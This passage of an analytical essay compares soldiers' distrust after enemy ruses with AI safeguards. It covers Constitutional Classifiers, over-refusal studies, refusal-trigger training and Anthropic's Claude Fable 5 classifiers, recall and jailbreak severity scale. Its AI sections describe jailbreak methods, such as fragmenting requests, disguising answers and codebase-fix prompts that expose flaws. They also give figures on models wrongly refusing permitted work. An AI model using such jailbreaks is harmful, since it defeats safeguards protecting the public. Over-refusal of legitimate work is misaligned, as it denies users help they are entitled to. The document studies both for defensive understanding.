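The voices belonged to the hostages. A camera on an army dog killed in the building had recorded them, but the army found the camera only after the shooting. The signs were probably genuine too, since they gave the right number and hung 200 metres from where the men died. The army had found nothing that linked the note to hostages.

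Suspicion can therefore grow even when no new impostors appear. If soldiers count every unchecked plea as a trick, they will overestimate how common impostors are and trust the next plea even less. They can correct the estimate only by finding out later which pleas were real, which is hard during a battle.

The inquiry also gives no example of Hamas fighters in Shejaiya using a white flag to fake a surrender. An Israeli military official said that Hamas fighters wore civilian clothes to deceive the army, according to Michigan Public (2023). The shirtless men had partly addressed that suspicion by showing that they weren't wearing explosive vests.

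Nothing in the findings suggests that the army had changed its written rule. The German broadcaster DW reported that, after the first inquiry, an Israeli official said both shootings had broken the rules of engagement. According to The Jerusalem Post, the final inquiry also found a clear breach, but the army took no immediate action against the soldiers because the circumstances were so complex.

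Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, said the soldiers had acted without malice but that the deaths were preventable. He said soldiers need "a moment of examination before firing" when there is no immediate threat and no clearly identified enemy, but he did not ask for a stricter or looser default. He also ordered commanders to give troops photographs of the hostages and information about their possible locations, because the inquiry had found that soldiers were not prepared for hostages to reach them on their own. Past deception helps to explain the first two deaths, but the third resulted more from poor communication, since the battalion commander had heard the man's plea and tried to protect him.

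### Buying time at a checkpoint

A checkpoint can create the moment that Halevi asked for by making drivers stop further away. After the van shooting, Johnson ordered signs in Arabic telling people to stop well short of his vehicles. Human rights groups urged commanders to add speed bumps, cones and bright lights, according to Global Policy Forum. American forces also adopted graduated warnings, which they called "escalation of force". Truthout lists the steps in a US military manual:

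1. Soldiers use horns, flash-bang devices, lights and flares.
2. They fire warning shots into the air or near the vehicle.
3. They fire at the tyres and engine.
4. As a last resort, they fire at the driver.

Each step gives an innocent driver another chance to stop, and the soldiers learn more about a driver who doesn't. A bomber can easily pose as a taxi driver, but stopping far from the soldiers would defeat his purpose, much as removing the malware link would defeat a spammer's. Distance also protects whoever does the checking. The four soldiers near Najaf died because they went up to the taxi to inspect it. Days later, according to PBS NewsHour (2003), a pregnant woman got out of a car near the Haditha dam and screamed, and the car exploded as soldiers approached, killing three of them.

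A driver who ignores a warning may have misunderstood it. Global Policy Forum noted that some drivers mistook warning shots for an attack and sped up to escape. PBS NewsHour reported that Marines in Nasiriya fired on a minivan in April 2003 after its driver passed warning signs, ignored hand signals and drove through a winding barrier, and that their command later expressed regret.

The military did not track civilian deaths in such incidents earlier in the war, according to Stars and Stripes' *US seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006), so nobody can compare deaths before and after the first remedies. For the later period, Macdonald (2006) reported military statistics showing that civilian deaths fell from an average of seven a week in 2005 to four a week in January 2006 and one a week by June, after orders to improve checkpoint procedures.

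Incidents seem to have fallen much less than deaths. Democracy Now!'s *350 Iraqi Civilians Killed at US Checkpoints in '05* (2006) reported about 4,000 incidents in 2005, or 77 a week. There were about 50 in one week of June 2006. We would expect this if soldiers were resolving more encounters before the last step. But one week is a small sample, and *Rights Groups Urge US to Release Statistics on Iraqi Casualties* (2006) reported that humanitarian groups were sceptical because the military released no detailed breakdown. The improvement also may not have lasted. The military later counted 429 civilians killed or wounded at checkpoints since June 2006, with the monthly number rising.

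Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, the second-ranking American general in Iraq, had a military reason for wanting fewer shootings. He told Stars and Stripes that each one created more people who would shoot at Americans and plant bombs. If he was right, a false alarm at a checkpoint raises the share of hostile people soldiers will meet later. The simple threshold formula leaves out this effect.

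### Past ruses as an excuse

After a wrongful killing, soldiers and their commanders have a motive to blame enemy deception. The day after the van shooting, a Central Command spokesman called it part of "a trend of this regime using civilians" to harm coalition forces, but admitted that nobody yet knew why the women and children were in the van (RFE/RL, 2003). Nothing in the family's account suggests that the Iraqi government had sent them.

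Official investigations may not expose such excuses. By October 2003 the US military had announced the results of five investigations into civilian deaths in Iraq, all of which cleared the soldiers. Human Rights Watch (2003) re-examined two and found evidence of excessive force. In one, soldiers fired on an unmarked Iraqi police car, and a witness said an officer was killed after he got out with his hands raised, shouting that he was police.

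An inquiry limited to whether soldiers obeyed orders can also miss a problem with the orders. The ACLU's *Documents received from the Department of the Army* include a 2005 case in which car bombs had killed two soldiers and new procedures required troops to err "on the side of personal safety at all times". A soldier who followed that instruction could still fire too readily.

Sincere fear of deception does not make a shooting lawful, as the Israeli army's finding of a breach without malice shows. To judge whether the fear was sincere, investigators need evidence from before the shooting, such as dated reports of a ruse, proof that the soldiers who fired knew of those reports, and the soldiers' orders. The earlier ruse should also have involved the same sign that the people who were shot had used. In Shejaiya, the earlier ruse mostly involved calls for help and lures into buildings, which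 explains distrust of a shout better than distrust of a white flag.

Sometimes the person killed is the deceiver. The U.S. Army Criminal Investigation Command (2005) examined an alleged murder in Iraq and concluded that the dead man had shown a white flag on his rifle, then lowered the weapon and fired at the soldiers before they shot him. His own conduct justified the shooting, without reference to anyone else's.

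Investigators can use radio recordings and video to check whether soldiers used the time they had, and can compare how the same unit treated other people who showed the sign. Johnson's company let the group with white flags pass and held its fire when other cars turned round, which suggests his men were reacting to the van's approach and had not taken the taxi bombing as permission to shoot any civilian.

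## What experiments show about attack resistance and wrongful refusal

Experiments on language models can test whether making a system harder to exploit means turning away more innocent people. Researchers can send the same requests to a model with and without a safeguard, count the attacks that get through and the harmless requests the model refuses, then change the safeguard and try again. This is close to replaying the same event under a different rule, which nobody can do after a checkpoint shooting to see who would have lived.

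### One safeguard, rebuilt several times

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has published a series of results on a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Explaining high-school chemistry is on the permitted side, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is on the forbidden side. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they turned such a list into a safeguard:

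1. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for both sides of the list.
2. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Two classifiers learn from the results. One checks each request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

Anthropic's researchers designed their first prototype safeguard to put resisting attacks above almost everything else, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method for getting detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports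 they submitted described a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

Sharma and colleagues then trained better classifiers on the same rules, and refusals fell to about 1.74% of traffic. When they replayed a sample of the testers' prompts, the prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, 0.5% of the time against the prototype, and even less often against the improved version. These results suggest that strong protection doesn't require mass refusal. However, the testers had aimed their attacks at the prototype, so a new round might have found weaknesses specific to the improved version.

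The improved version had a longer list of permitted content, more varied training examples and new thresholds. New thresholds alone could not have reduced both missed attacks and false alarms, so the classifiers must also have become better at telling attacks from harmless requests. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues held the false-alarm rate fixed and found that classifiers generally caught more attacks when they were larger and trained on more data.

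The version of Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic presented as practical in 2025 covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and required 23.7% more computation. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Participants in a bug bounty still found one universal jailbreak against this first generation.

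### What changed in 2026

Further testing showed that attackers could get past the two classifiers because neither read the question and answer together. Attackers scattered a request among harmless-looking fragments, or had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed much of this weakness in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by using a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question.

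The disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of this kind reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. But the loss varied a good deal, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that weaken the model less.

Reading every exchange in full took 50% more computing than the older system, so the researchers added a first check that needs little computing. This check is a linear probe, a formula that adds up weighted measurements of the model's internal activity while it writes. During training, the probe's score is averaged over 16 tokens, or fragments of text, so that one odd word does not get a harmless answer flagged. If the score is high, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the final decision combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at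 45%.

Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sends about 5,500 to the second stage, and the system refuses about 50. More than 99% of the exchanges the probe flags therefore still get an answer. The probe can flag exchanges broadly because a flag only leads to a closer check. The two stages also work better together because the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes.

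| System | Share of real traffic refused | Result against attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Same rules, better training | About 1.74% | Fewer successes than the prototype on replayed attacks |
| 2025 version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without it | Automated jailbreak success cut from 86% to 4.4% |
| 2026 version | 0.05% | No universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours |

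Anthropic calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop. But Cunningham and colleagues also measured a system of the older design that refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Compared with that system, refusals fell by about a third.

The new designs were also harder to break. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the older design, two in 226,000 and five in 569,000 on the two intermediate designs, and one in 198,000 on the final system. One vulnerability is too few to rank the final system above the intermediate designs, but together the three new designs had less than half the older one's rate of vulnerabilities, and each refused less traffic. The final system's clearest advantage over the intermediate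 designs is that it costs about an eighth as much as the cheaper of the two.

Experts working outside the bounty programme, with automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate systems. Nobody had found one for the final system after 1,736 hours, which shows that it is hard to break but is weaker evidence of what a well-funded group could do in a year.

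A refusal rate of one in 2,000 also doesn't show who gets refused. If 1% of traffic concerned chemistry and biology and all the refusals fell there, the system would refuse 5% of those conversations, and a toxicologist could be refused every week while users in other fields never were. How concentrated refusals really are is unknown, but Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

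These experiments show that a developer can reduce both successful attacks and wrongful refusals, at least while its classifiers have room to improve. They provide less evidence about exceptions for particular people, because the attackers mostly hid what they were asking for and did not need to pose as someone who qualified for one.

### Two correlations that seem to disagree

Studies comparing models have produced conflicting results. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between refusing harmless requests and giving harmful answers.

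Cui and colleagues made their harmless prompts by asking a language model to write harmful requests and then rewrite them as innocent ones that sounded similar. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, but the correlation was calculated from a "hard" subset of about 1,000, selected because several leading models had already refused them. This subset is useful for exposing over-refusal but is a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter it.

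Both sides of their comparison are refusal rates. A model that refuses any prompt containing an alarming word will score high on both, so some correlation is almost inevitable. For harmful prompts, Al Hasan and Biswas instead measured how often the model's answer was unsafe. A model that answers a hateful question by correcting its premise has not refused, but it has done no harm, so the audit counts the answer as safe.

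The samples differ too. Cui and colleagues included the main commercial models of 2023 and 2024. The audit covers only models with published weights, most of them small, and several come from regional developers whose safety training may have been less thorough. Four examples from its results on OR-Bench prompts show how widely they vary:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
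|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two kinds of error are effectively independent, but their numbers don't quite support that. The correlation depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which was developed for India, refuses far more than any other and is also fairly unsafe. Without it, the audit's published rates give a correlation of about −0.4, meaning that models which refused more harmless requests tended to give fewer harmful answers. Using ranks, as Cui and colleagues did, gives about −0.3 even with Airavata included. Both figures point towards a modest trade-off, though with so few models either could be due to chance.

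Noisy measurement may have weakened the correlation further. The audit's two judges, both language models, agreed almost perfectly on which harmless requests a model had refused (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly on which answers were harmful (0.356). That much noise in a measure tends to make its correlation with anything else look smaller than it is.

The two studies are therefore compatible. OR-Bench suggests that making a model more cautious usually increases its refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B nevertheless did well on both measures, while Airavata refused a great deal without being safe. Neither correlation is good evidence about attack resistance, because the harmful prompts were mostly plain requests rather than jailbreaks.

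Cui and colleagues added published jailbreak defences to two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-70B. Most of the defences made the models refuse more harmful prompts and more harmless ones. The defence that showed the model examples of how to respond to harmful requests produced the most refusals of both kinds. Instructing a model to be helpful and safe had a similar effect, but the increase in refusals of harmless prompts varied by model. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones, while Mistral's large model refused about 20% more and 10% more. A defence added in a hurry will probably resemble these, whereas a large team had to retrain Constitutional Classifiers repeatedly to achieve their gains.

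### When stating an authorisation made things worse

None of these studies varied what users said about themselves. The best evidence on that comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from these students. They all had permission to do the work, so the researchers treated every refusal as a false alarm. They studied three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B.

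The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. If a request contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", the rate was 30.5%, compared with 11.2% otherwise. One would expect some of this from a cautious model, since attackers use those words too. The effect of stating an authorisation, for example by mentioning the contest or the "blue team" of defenders, is more surprising:

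| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| No stated authorisation | 11.6% |
| Stated authorisation | 21.8% |
| The same tasks after removing the statement | 13.7% |
| Attack vocabulary, no stated authorisation | 28.7% |
| Attack vocabulary and stated authorisation | 50.0% |

Students might have mentioned their authorisation mainly when they were asking for something risky, which could explain the difference between the first two rows. To test this, Campbell and colleagues had a language model rewrite the requests without the statement of authorisation. Refusals fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the statement itself caused some of them.

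But rewriting a request changes more than one thing. In the researchers' published example, the rewrite also turned a competition try-out into a "challenge" and dropped a remark about training athletes. They do not report a comparison with rewrites that kept the authorisation. Some of the students' refused requests might have succeeded after any rewording, because models can be erratic about wording. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) collected about 10,000 prompts in groups with the same meaning and found models accepting one version and refusing another. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused just under 5% of the prompts. By the study's measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals seriously contradicted its treatment of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

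The most striking percentages also come from small samples. The published rates imply that roughly 130 requests stated an authorisation, so the rewriting prevented about ten refusals. Only about ten requests combined a stated authorisation with attack vocabulary, and the models refused five of them. That 50% refusal rate could easily have been 30% or 70% in another year's contest.

Software assigned all these labels by searching for keywords, which probably inflated the refusal rates. People who read a sample of 200 replies counted 35% as refusals, while the software counted 50%. The software treated phrases such as "potentially malicious" as signs of refusal, so it would have misclassified a useful answer that described a suspicious file in those words. This could affect malware analysis in particular, where the reported refusal rate was 34.3%. System hardening, which means configuring a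 computer to resist attack, had the highest rate at 43.8%, and log analysis had no refusals. The software also counted loose phrases such as "our network" as statements of authorisation.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why an authorisation might backfire. It may draw attention to the sensitivity of the request, or the models may have learned that people who state their credentials are often attempting a jailbreak. The second explanation would closely fit the claimed mechanism, since impostors would have made models suspicious of a statement that should reassure them, but it remains a hypothesis. The study includes no attackers and does not examine the models' training data, so it cannot show how many false claims they had learned from.

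Evidence about the situation seemed to work slightly better than evidence about the person. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) found that students who described an attack already in progress were somewhat more likely to get help, though the advantage disappeared when they also used attack vocabulary or stated an authorisation. An attacker could invent an emergency as easily as a job title, so one option is to rely less on both kinds of evidence. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing how much an answer to a cybersecurity request would help attackers against how much it would help defenders, without depending on the user's stated intent or banning whole topics.

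The refusal rates come from models that are now two years old. The newer classifiers show how quickly such rates can change, so 12.2% and 21.8% are not reliable estimates for current models. It would be more useful to retest the possible effect of authorisation claims, because models are still trained on records of past attacks.

### How refusal spreads to harmless wording

Safety training can produce this kind of error even when nobody has told the model to distrust a word or a claim. Developers commonly train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, but those requests also contain harmless phrases. A request for help making a video of fake customer testimonials, for example, may include "can you help me" and "create a video". Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that the model learns to associate these phrases with refusal too, and call them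 refusal triggers.

To test this, they took harmful requests from the training data and had GPT-4o remove the harm while keeping everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then trained models to minimise

*α* × (error on harmful examples) + (1 − *α*) × (error on harmless examples)

where *α* sets how much weight the harmful examples get. Before training, one Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful examples alone (*α* = 1), it refused all of them. With *α* at 0.2, so that harmless examples carried four fifths of the weight, it still refused 71%. When the researchers reworded the requests to be less and less like the originals, the rate fell to 45%. Refusal had spread furthest to the harmless requests that most resembled the harmful ones.

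If this account is right, imitation could hurt honest users even when no designer decides to drop an exception. Suppose the training data includes many jailbreaks that begin with a false claim to be a security researcher, each paired with a refusal. The claim itself could come to trigger refusals, making the model more likely to refuse a real researcher who mentions the job. Xue and colleagues did not test such claims. Researchers could test for this effect by training two copies of a model, one with such examples and one without, and comparing how they respond to honest professionals.

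The usual remedy is to mix in harmless examples from a general collection. Xue and colleagues found that this works badly because the examples look nothing like the triggers. In one test, a Llama 3 model trained with about 22,000 general examples refused 57% of ordinary conversational requests and 96% of grade-school maths problems. When they replaced these examples with only 248 cleaned-up versions of the harmful requests, refusals fell to 21% and 1%. The researchers say their method brought refusals below the level before safety training, but the 21% for conversational requests is still above the model's original 5%.

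Their method also reduced protection somewhat. On one set of harmful requests, the model complied 8% of the time, compared with 1.4% after training with the general examples and 86% before any safety training. When the researchers used harmless examples that were less like the harmful ones, compliance fell to about 4%, but refusals of ordinary requests rose to 55–60%. A developer using this method still has to trade compliance with harmful requests against refusal of ordinary ones, but the tradeoff is much better than before.

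Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, blame a different part of the training examples, the stock sentence that typically comes before the reason for a refusal (such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"). They argue that because this sentence is the same for every harmful request, it teaches the model to react to superficial features that those requests share. They trained otherwise identical models on the full refusals, on the stock sentences alone and on the reasons alone.

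Llama-3.1-8B trained on full refusals answered 40% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, while a version trained only on the reasons for refusing answered 65%. The first version refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, and the second gave instructions. Jailbreak-style prompts succeeded about equally often against both, averaging 21% and 20% across four sets. The reasons-only model complied with 2% of plainly harmful requests in one test, the same as before, and 6% in another, up from 2%.

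Training on reasons that named the specific act reduced wrongful refusals more than training on general reasons. A model that learned why counterfeiting money is wrong answered 75% of the harmless look-alikes, while one that learned only that "this kind of behavior" is illegal answered 63%. The more specific training also raised compliance on the two sets of harmful requests, by one and three percentage points.

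## How Anthropic widened and then narrowed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's latest experimental classifiers refused about one ordinary exchange in 2,000. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026, were much more noticeable. In little more than three weeks, researchers at Amazon found a way past them, the US government forced the model off the market, and Anthropic brought it back with stricter safeguards. Anthropic then loosened the safeguards over the following months. The company explained most of these steps in public, so the case allows an unusually close test of whether exploitation drove the stricter default.

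### A wide margin at launch

On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend networks and infrastructure. Anthropic said at the launch that Fable 5's classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier fired, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. This "fallback" does less harm than a refusal because legitimate users still get an answer, though perhaps not one good enough for a difficult task.

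Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company decides where a classifier should start blocking. Cybersecurity requests range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, with ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws in a program, in between. Anthropic wanted to block both the ambiguous and the harmful requests. Because classifiers make mistakes and a jailbreak can make a request look safer than it is, the company also blocked some requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. A weak jailbreak then gets an attacker only as far as this margin, not to the dangerous answers. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than for any earlier model and accepted that it would block more harmless requests. In signal detection terms, this moves the criterion without improving the classifier's sensitivity.

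The classifiers blocked almost all of biology, whereas earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it was no longer sure that the narrower block was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and models had become better at real scientific work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published two months later, added that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The two are hard to tell apart because legitimate work often looks dangerous. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

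This reasoning closely matches the claimed mechanism, with a research purpose as the sign and weapon-makers as the imitators. But Anthropic's evidence that such people exist was a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run biological and chemical weapons programmes. The company described no case of anyone presenting weapons work to Claude as research. Admiral Crowe had similarly discounted the Iranian airliner's civilian code because an attacker could have sent one.

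Anthropic also gave a reason unrelated to impostors. It wanted to release the model soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have taken weeks or months and denied Fable 5 to everybody in the meantime, including people who never ask about biology. Blocking one subject was therefore more permissive than delaying the release.

Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so wrongful blocks must have been rarer, but they were common for some users. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO, a trade magazine, that Fable 5 had handed his routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. The same happened to Osmani, a software developer, with a statistics calculator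 for clinical-trial data. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be reacting to cybersecurity as a subject, without distinguishing defence from attack.

### Safeguards that users could not see

The original *System Card*, the technical report that accompanied the model, announced that Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness for people developing frontier language models, for example when they asked about training infrastructure or chip design. Anthropic was concerned that models could speed up their own development. Unlike the fallbacks, these limits would "not be visible to the user", so a researcher could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best.

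Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be targeted more narrowly. The argument is somewhat persuasive. An attacker who is notified of a block learns that a particular wording failed and can change it and try again, much as Lowd and Meek's attackers learned to beat a spam filter from the outside. A broader safeguard makes such attempts less rewarding. Without a notice, the attacker can't easily tell a blocked answer from a poor one, so the designer can draw the line closer to the requests it most wants to stop.

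But secrecy also means that honest users don't know to rephrase, complain or switch to another model, as they could after seeing a fallback notice. They may instead build on a quietly weakened answer. The developer also hears fewer complaints, so it learns less about its false alarms.

Anthropic reversed course and apologised. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) records the revision on 11 June, two days after the launch. By Anthropic's reasoning, a visible safeguard has to cover more harmless requests to stop the same attackers. Being open with users about a safeguard can therefore push a policy towards default-deny, even if the attackers probing it never impersonate anyone.

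### Off the market after three days

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The Commerce Department used national security export controls to impose the restriction, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Americans therefore lost access without any foreigner needing to pose as one.

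The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), Amazon reportedly shared the report with the Trump administration, and the White House became concerned about China's access to the model. Anthropic said the order contained no details.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness this narrow, new releases would nearly stop across the industry. But it supported the government having the power to block unsafe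 releases, provided the law set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

By 30 June Anthropic had also reported that, in one case, Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Many less capable models could also find the flaws in Amazon's report, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those results are right, taking Fable 5 away prevented very little harm of this kind, because attackers could have used many other models.

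Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. The government could also reasonably worry that a technique that had got past a classifier once might work on more dangerous requests than those in the report, and three days after the release it was hard to know how widely it would work. Britain's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief test. An outside bug bounty, however, had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the order and found both extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with a recall, unless the department cared more about who could use the model than about how well its safeguards worked.

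### What the July classifier cost

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that weeks of negotiation had brought significant progress and that the company had committed to working with the government on security assessments. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

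Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained in close cooperation with the government. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic said, the model might give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

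Mercor, a company that tests models on professional tasks, compared Fable 5 before and after its return:

| Type of work | Score in June | Score in July |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging with data from a running system | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Software integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The safeguards mostly disrupted debugging, probably because a programmer looking for the cause of a crash and an attacker looking for a way in both search a system for faults. Some users thought Anthropic had made the model less intelligent. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software blog post (paddo, 2026), the model had not changed, and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

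After the return, Anthropic published a list of what it wanted Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to "known good actors" |
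| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

Lee's incident response and the hospital analyst's question about malware both belong in the last class. By Anthropic's own standard, blocking either would be a mistake.

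Anthropic deliberately blocked penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. These testers ask for the same things as criminals, and Anthropic wrote that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Anyone can claim to be authorised, so the company blocked the whole class until it had a better way of checking. This is the clearest support for the claimed mechanism in the Fable 5 case, because Anthropic chose default-deny when it had no sign of authorisation that attackers couldn't copy. However, Anthropic did not say that a rise in false claims had made it withdraw an exception, and it had launched Fable 5 without one.

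### Grading jailbreaks by what attackers gain

The recall showed how far a developer and a government can differ over the same jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, with each level several times as serious as the one below. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

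1. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
2. Breadth measures how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
3. Ease of weaponization measures how little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
4. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, because no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero. The rule follows the same reasoning as the earlier calculation about attackers' substitutes.

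Amazon's bypass would probably also score zero, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. A government that had accepted the scale beforehand would have found it harder to justify a recall, and Anthropic could have avoided blocking routine debugging. The scale could keep minor exploits from expanding what models refuse by default. It would constrain developers as well as governments, since in June Anthropic trained a classifier against a technique that it did not consider a real danger.

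The draft has weaknesses. Its baseline depends on what other models offer, so a dangerous skill stops counting as a gain once enough of them offer it, even if none of them should. Assessors may raise a score above the calculated level, for instance when a weakness will take a long time to fix, but may never lower it. The scale also measures only what attackers gain, not how many programmers a fix would hinder, so a developer could still respond to a moderate jailbreak with a classifier that does more harm than the jailbreak.

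### Looser safeguards from August to November

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could again explain symptoms and laboratory results, teach biology and help clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work. Because their questions look like weapons research, they had to wait for a programme that would verify who they were.

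The cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, produced 60% fewer false positives, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model shows that the loosening was partly a change of policy. Anthropic now let everybody use the model to look for flaws in source code, but still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs because attackers often have only the compiled version. Such a change reduces refusals even if the classifier gets no better at distinguishing attackers from defenders.

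Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. With its safeguards off, it turned known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for its predecessor. The margin also lowered performance on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below the less restricted Mythos 5.1, and paddo notes that the tasks behind the gap had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

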